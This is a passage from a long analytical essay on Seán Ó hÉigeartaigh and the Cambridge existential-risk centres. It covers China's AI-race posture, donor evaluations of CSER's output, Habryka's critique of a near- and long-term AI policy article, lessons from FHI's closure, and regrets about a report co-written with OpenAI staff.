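However, a story that suits a company can still be true, so the argument depends on the evidence about China. That evidence is good on what the Chinese government says it wants, but weaker on what Chinese companies might do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees that people there talk less about AGI, but names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions. Both run companies with some of the country's best models. Liu points out that Chinese companies spend far less than American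 ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves note that Chinese developers have matched leading Western models, so Chinese companies may be less far behind in what they can build than the spending suggests. The government's position could also change. Its five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious promise to explore ways of developing general AI.

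The authors have interests of their own. Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's work depends on Chinese institutions cooperating, and *Transformer*, which Hashim edits, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. But here they also criticised their own side, as Liu's article lists that foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race.

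In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", but claim only that China is not obviously racing, at least in public. They add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

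Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that talk of an AI race could start one. If Chinese leaders become convinced that America is seeking permanent dominance through AI, they may decide that they have to race after all. Rendall and colleagues share this fear. Talk of a race already seems to be hurting people in China who want more caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, around the time of the 2025 conference in Shanghai. According to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, one Chinese participant complained that the plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules at home.

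## How do he and others judge those years?

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of CSER came from people deciding where to donate. In December 2016 a writer using the name Larks reviewed that year's AI safety research for effective altruists, comparing each organisation's output with its spending. Larks, who had a background in finance, likened the work to a securities analyst's and repeated the review in the following years.

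### Papers and budgets

CSER did badly at first. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, which covers 2016 despite its title, Larks credited the centre with helping to win the £10 million for CFI. But Larks found no research on CSER's website, and called it "somewhat disappointing" that the centre had made nothing public after several years. CSER had explained that it had papers in peer review that it could not share yet. Larks advised it to post work without waiting for the journals.

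Ó hÉigeartaigh answered a year later, when Larks raised the point again. He wrote that CSER's first researcher had arrived in autumn 2015, so the centre had been doing research for about a year when Larks first judged it. Before that researcher arrived, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the centre's only employee, and he worked part-time. He thought it was a lot to ask new researchers to learn an unfamiliar field and get a paper through peer review within a year.

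The dates support his account. Larks did not judge another new group, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, because it had opened only that August and had no track record. Most of CSER's researchers had also been in their jobs for less than a year, but after the publicity of 2012, CSER looked like an established centre that had done very little.

By the time Larks wrote *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers 2017, there were papers to assess. Larks thought Yang Liu's work on the foundations of decision theory dealt with a valuable topic, but found it strange that two of the papers did not mention CSER. In a third, Liu and Price argued that while people are still deciding what to do, they have no definite degree of confidence about what they will do. Larks was not convinced, because someone who is still deciding would presumably prefer one side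 of a bet at some odds. Larks also could not see a direct link to AI safety.

CSER also looked expensive. Larks put its annual budget at around £750,000, with a bit less than half going on AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group without a central office that studied a similar range of risks, spent about $117,000 in total and published a great deal. Larks wrote the final choice of charities in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In each of the first three years, Larks included GCRI among the chosen charities but not CSER.

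Ó hÉigeartaigh does not seem to have minded losing to GCRI. He had urged effective altruists to support it, in a comment on the first review and again a year later. He argued that GCRI had done useful work with very little money, was less able than the bigger groups to raise funds elsewhere, and had never had the chance to show what it could do with a proper budget.

For 2018 Larks's verdict was milder. CSER had published more than before, and Larks accepted that the earlier gap might have been a matter of timing. The new complaint was that its researchers chose a "somewhat eclectic" set of topics, which might make them less effective. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that most of the postdocs had started in mid-2016 and had finished their first papers during 2017. Much of the leadership's time in those two years, and his own in particular, had gone into setting up CFI. He said that 2018 was a better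 guide to CSER's normal output, that 2019 would be higher, and that the review had left out 14 publications, which he listed. (Larks had included at least one of them among the sources.)

The list is a good answer to the complaint about quantity, but it somewhat supports the one about range. It includes papers on waterbird conservation, the environmental costs of high-yield farming, invasive species, the protection of disaster victims in China and Japan, and the evolution of brains and behaviour. Only a few concern AI. This mix was a natural result of how CSER had recruited, but someone who wanted to fund AI safety research would have found little of it there.

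A reader then asked Ó hÉigeartaigh which of these papers he was proudest of. His choices included the classification of catastrophic risks, the report on malicious uses of AI, and the student paper that led to the parliamentary group. He also named a horizon scan of 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, which CSER's researchers presented at a 2017 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. Participants told them that such exercises were useful because the treaty has too little money and support to keep up with the science.

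He was judging papers partly by whether institutions could use them, while Larks considered almost nothing but the papers themselves. Larks did this partly because it is hard to tell who deserves the credit when attitudes change, but also doubted that CSER's sort of policy work was a good idea. On this view, governments would pass no useful rules until leading AI researchers agreed they were needed, and pressing for rules earlier would only turn those researchers against safety. Anyone who believes this will see little value in CSER's meetings with officials.

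Larks was equally wary of popular outreach, including an unnamed publicity project that CSER was planning in 2017. The project, led by Shahar Avin, turned out to be a modification of the computer game *Civilization V* that let players research superintelligence. The press coverage was less bad than Larks had feared.

### A bridge between two camps

A more fundamental criticism came in 2019 and concerned what CSER and CFI were trying to achieve. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, wrote in a short article that year, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that people who worried about AI had split into near-term and long-term camps, and that the split was a mistake.

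Oliver Habryka examined the article in *August 2019* (2019), a report on grants he helped choose for the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations from effective altruists. He found three main arguments. The first is that if developers build very advanced AI with today's machine learning, some design choices made now will be hard to undo later. The second is that if we can foresee long-term changes, such as lorry drivers losing their jobs to automation, governments can prepare by planning retraining. The third is that today's norms and institutions will still shape what people do with AI when it is much more powerful.

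Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave examples of how present decisions might matter. If regulators required AI systems' decisions to be understandable to people, more money would go to transparent systems and less to powerful but opaque ones. A firm rule that only a human may decide to kill could steer the whole field towards helping people instead of replacing them.

Habryka objected first to the article's definition of long-term issues. It put mass unemployment in the same category as AI that escapes human control, and its concrete examples were closer to unemployment. He thought the stakes differed by orders of magnitude. The article cited Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark for its idea of long-term issues but, in his reading, discussed none of the problems that worried them most.

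He also thought the policy ideas were confused. A machine-learning system that decides on a loan has learned many correlations, and there may be no principled explanation for its decision. Since nobody knew how to define explainability precisely enough for a law, he expected a law requiring it to be either meaningless or damaging. On weapons, he quoted Bostrom, who doubted that much would be gained by having a 19-year-old press a button whenever an instruction to fire appeared on a screen.

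Habryka's last objection was about politics. The economist Robin Hanson has compared policy debates to a tug-of-war, in which a newcomer achieves more by pulling the rope sideways than by joining a team. Habryka thought Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had joined a team, and that tying long-term risk to jobs and other contested subjects could make it harder to cooperate on that risk later. He read the article as an attempt at diplomacy between the two camps, and worried that such efforts by CSER and CFI might do more harm than good.

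The objection about categories seems right by the article's own aim. It was meant to bridge two sides, but readers new to the subject would have learned little from it about why some researchers feared extinction. The objection to regulation is less secure. Habryka said he assumed that governments could not yet pass any good AI regulation, which is close to Larks's view. Readers who think even imperfect early rules can be useful have less reason to accept his conclusion. He also said little against the third argument, about norms and institutions, apart from doubting the weapons example.

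His wider judgement of the two centres rested on much less evidence. He had read several of their papers over the years and talked to other people in the field, but he analysed only this article. He acknowledged that what he had written did not justify the broader claim, and said he was sharing it partly in the hope that someone might change his mind.

In the same round the fund gave $75,080, the largest of its 13 grants, for the work of Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at CFI. The grant was for research on the links between short-term and long-term AI policy, which was also the subject of the article. Habryka liked a paper in which she showed that popular principles for AI can conflict, for instance when automation makes life more convenient but leaves people with less chance to develop their own abilities. He also admired the independent thinking on her blog. He thought it would be good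 for her to follow her own ideas within CFI, and that other funders would probably restrict her more. He did see some value in the Cambridge centres, because they let young researchers explore many topics with relatively little supervision.

Whittlestone replied in the comments that there were probably some fundamental differences of approach, but she suspected that much of the disagreement came from poor communication. She said both centres could do more to explain their priorities to effective altruists. She offered to discuss it further, and Habryka was interested. Years later, when forum readers wanted to know about Habryka's objections to CSER and CFI, Sean_o_h recommended this critique as a good place to start.

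### The lessons of FHI

FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Many commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI for four years, thought Bostrom shared the blame. He agreed that Oxford had behaved very badly at times, but not much worse than one would expect of any ancient institution with thousands of employees. Bostrom had chosen to put his institute there and had benefited from Oxford's reputation, especially early on, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thought he should have learned to work within the university's rules or moved elsewhere.

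His main example dates from 2011. When he arrived, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had created a lot of extra work for the administrator. After that, he often worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

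Ó hÉigeartaigh praised Bostrom for defending intellectual independence, sometimes at real sacrifice, but criticized his administrative stubbornness. Bostrom fought over things that had little to do with research, down to fonts and expensive cups, and treated many dealings with the faculty as battles to win. Each dispute used up time and goodwill that FHI needed for more important ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

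Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at FHI, disagreed with him. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is strongest for the years before he left in 2015, and he thought relations had probably become too bad later for monthly meetings to repair. He stayed in touch and was still trying to find solutions with Oxford in 2022. But his account does not establish whether better manners would have saved FHI in its last years, and he suggested that readers ask three people who had held relevant posts after him. Someone who was good at handling administrators would also naturally think that this skill mattered a great deal. Even so, the story of the monthly meetings shows that at least some of FHI's early difficulties were avoidable.

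In an exchange with Habryka in the same discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh defended CSER and CFI but said both were quite different from what he would have created. He had taken the CSER job somewhat reluctantly, because Bostrom encouraged him to. Bostrom was a professor running his own institute, but Ó hÉigeartaigh was too junior for Cambridge to give him that sort of authority. He worked under a board of professors who mostly came from other fields and had other ideas. The founder who agreed with him most stayed out of running the centre, for reasons he considered sound.

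By 2015 he could see that this might limit his own intellectual influence. He talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him that he would do the most good by staying and giving what direction he could. Looking back, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that if he had wanted to carry out his own vision, he should have stayed in research, become a professor, and started something smaller a little later. He was also sure he had made some wrong strategic decisions, though he did not say which.

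In their criticisms, Larks and Habryka tended to treat CSER's choice of topics as a strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh usually answered for it. By his own account, though, he was carrying out a compromise among several people. He may have an interest in saying so, since it spreads the responsibility, but his account fits what we know of the first grants, which the founders headed and which leaned towards their own disciplines.

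### Second thoughts about OpenAI

He was more specific about a different kind of mistake, which was trusting OpenAI more because of the views of some people who worked there. In 2020 he co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could let outsiders check their claims about safety. Some of his co-authors worked at OpenAI. They personally supported independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers, and in some cases proposed these measures themselves.

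He later learned that OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile been putting clauses into staff contracts that could take away the shares of people who criticised the company after leaving. His co-authors had not known about the clauses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over his concerns about the company, had to give up 85% of his family's wealth, at least temporarily, to be free to speak. According to Sean_o_h, all the OpenAI staff who worked on the report have since left too, and some of the people he spoke to felt the company had used them.

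Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that he had probably helped to mislead others. Readers were likely to think better of OpenAI when they saw that independent academics had written a report with its policy staff. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and one report can have made only a small difference to the company's reputation. But his reasoning is hard to fault. His co-authors from OpenAI were sincere, and he could infer little from that about what the company would do.

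He made these remarks while criticising 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. It had released a video about AI risk, and when he followed the links from the video to its job listings, three of the top five jobs were at companies trying to build AGI. He wanted the site to mark such jobs as high-risk or list them separately, and to make sure applicants first read its article on whether to work at these companies. He suggested it could even ask them to fill in a short questionnaire, as people do before making a risky investment. He thought it was possible to do good inside an AI company, but that it took skill and experience many young applicants lack.

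Part of his complaint was that this flow of people and money had weakened academic research on AI safety. He also argued that safety work inside companies often helps them sell products. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. An early paper on the method, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, was possibly Larks's favourite of that year, according to *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*. So donors who thought some of the most exciting safety research was happening in companies had good reason to think so at the time, and they would have struggled to foresee how useful it would be to the companies' business.
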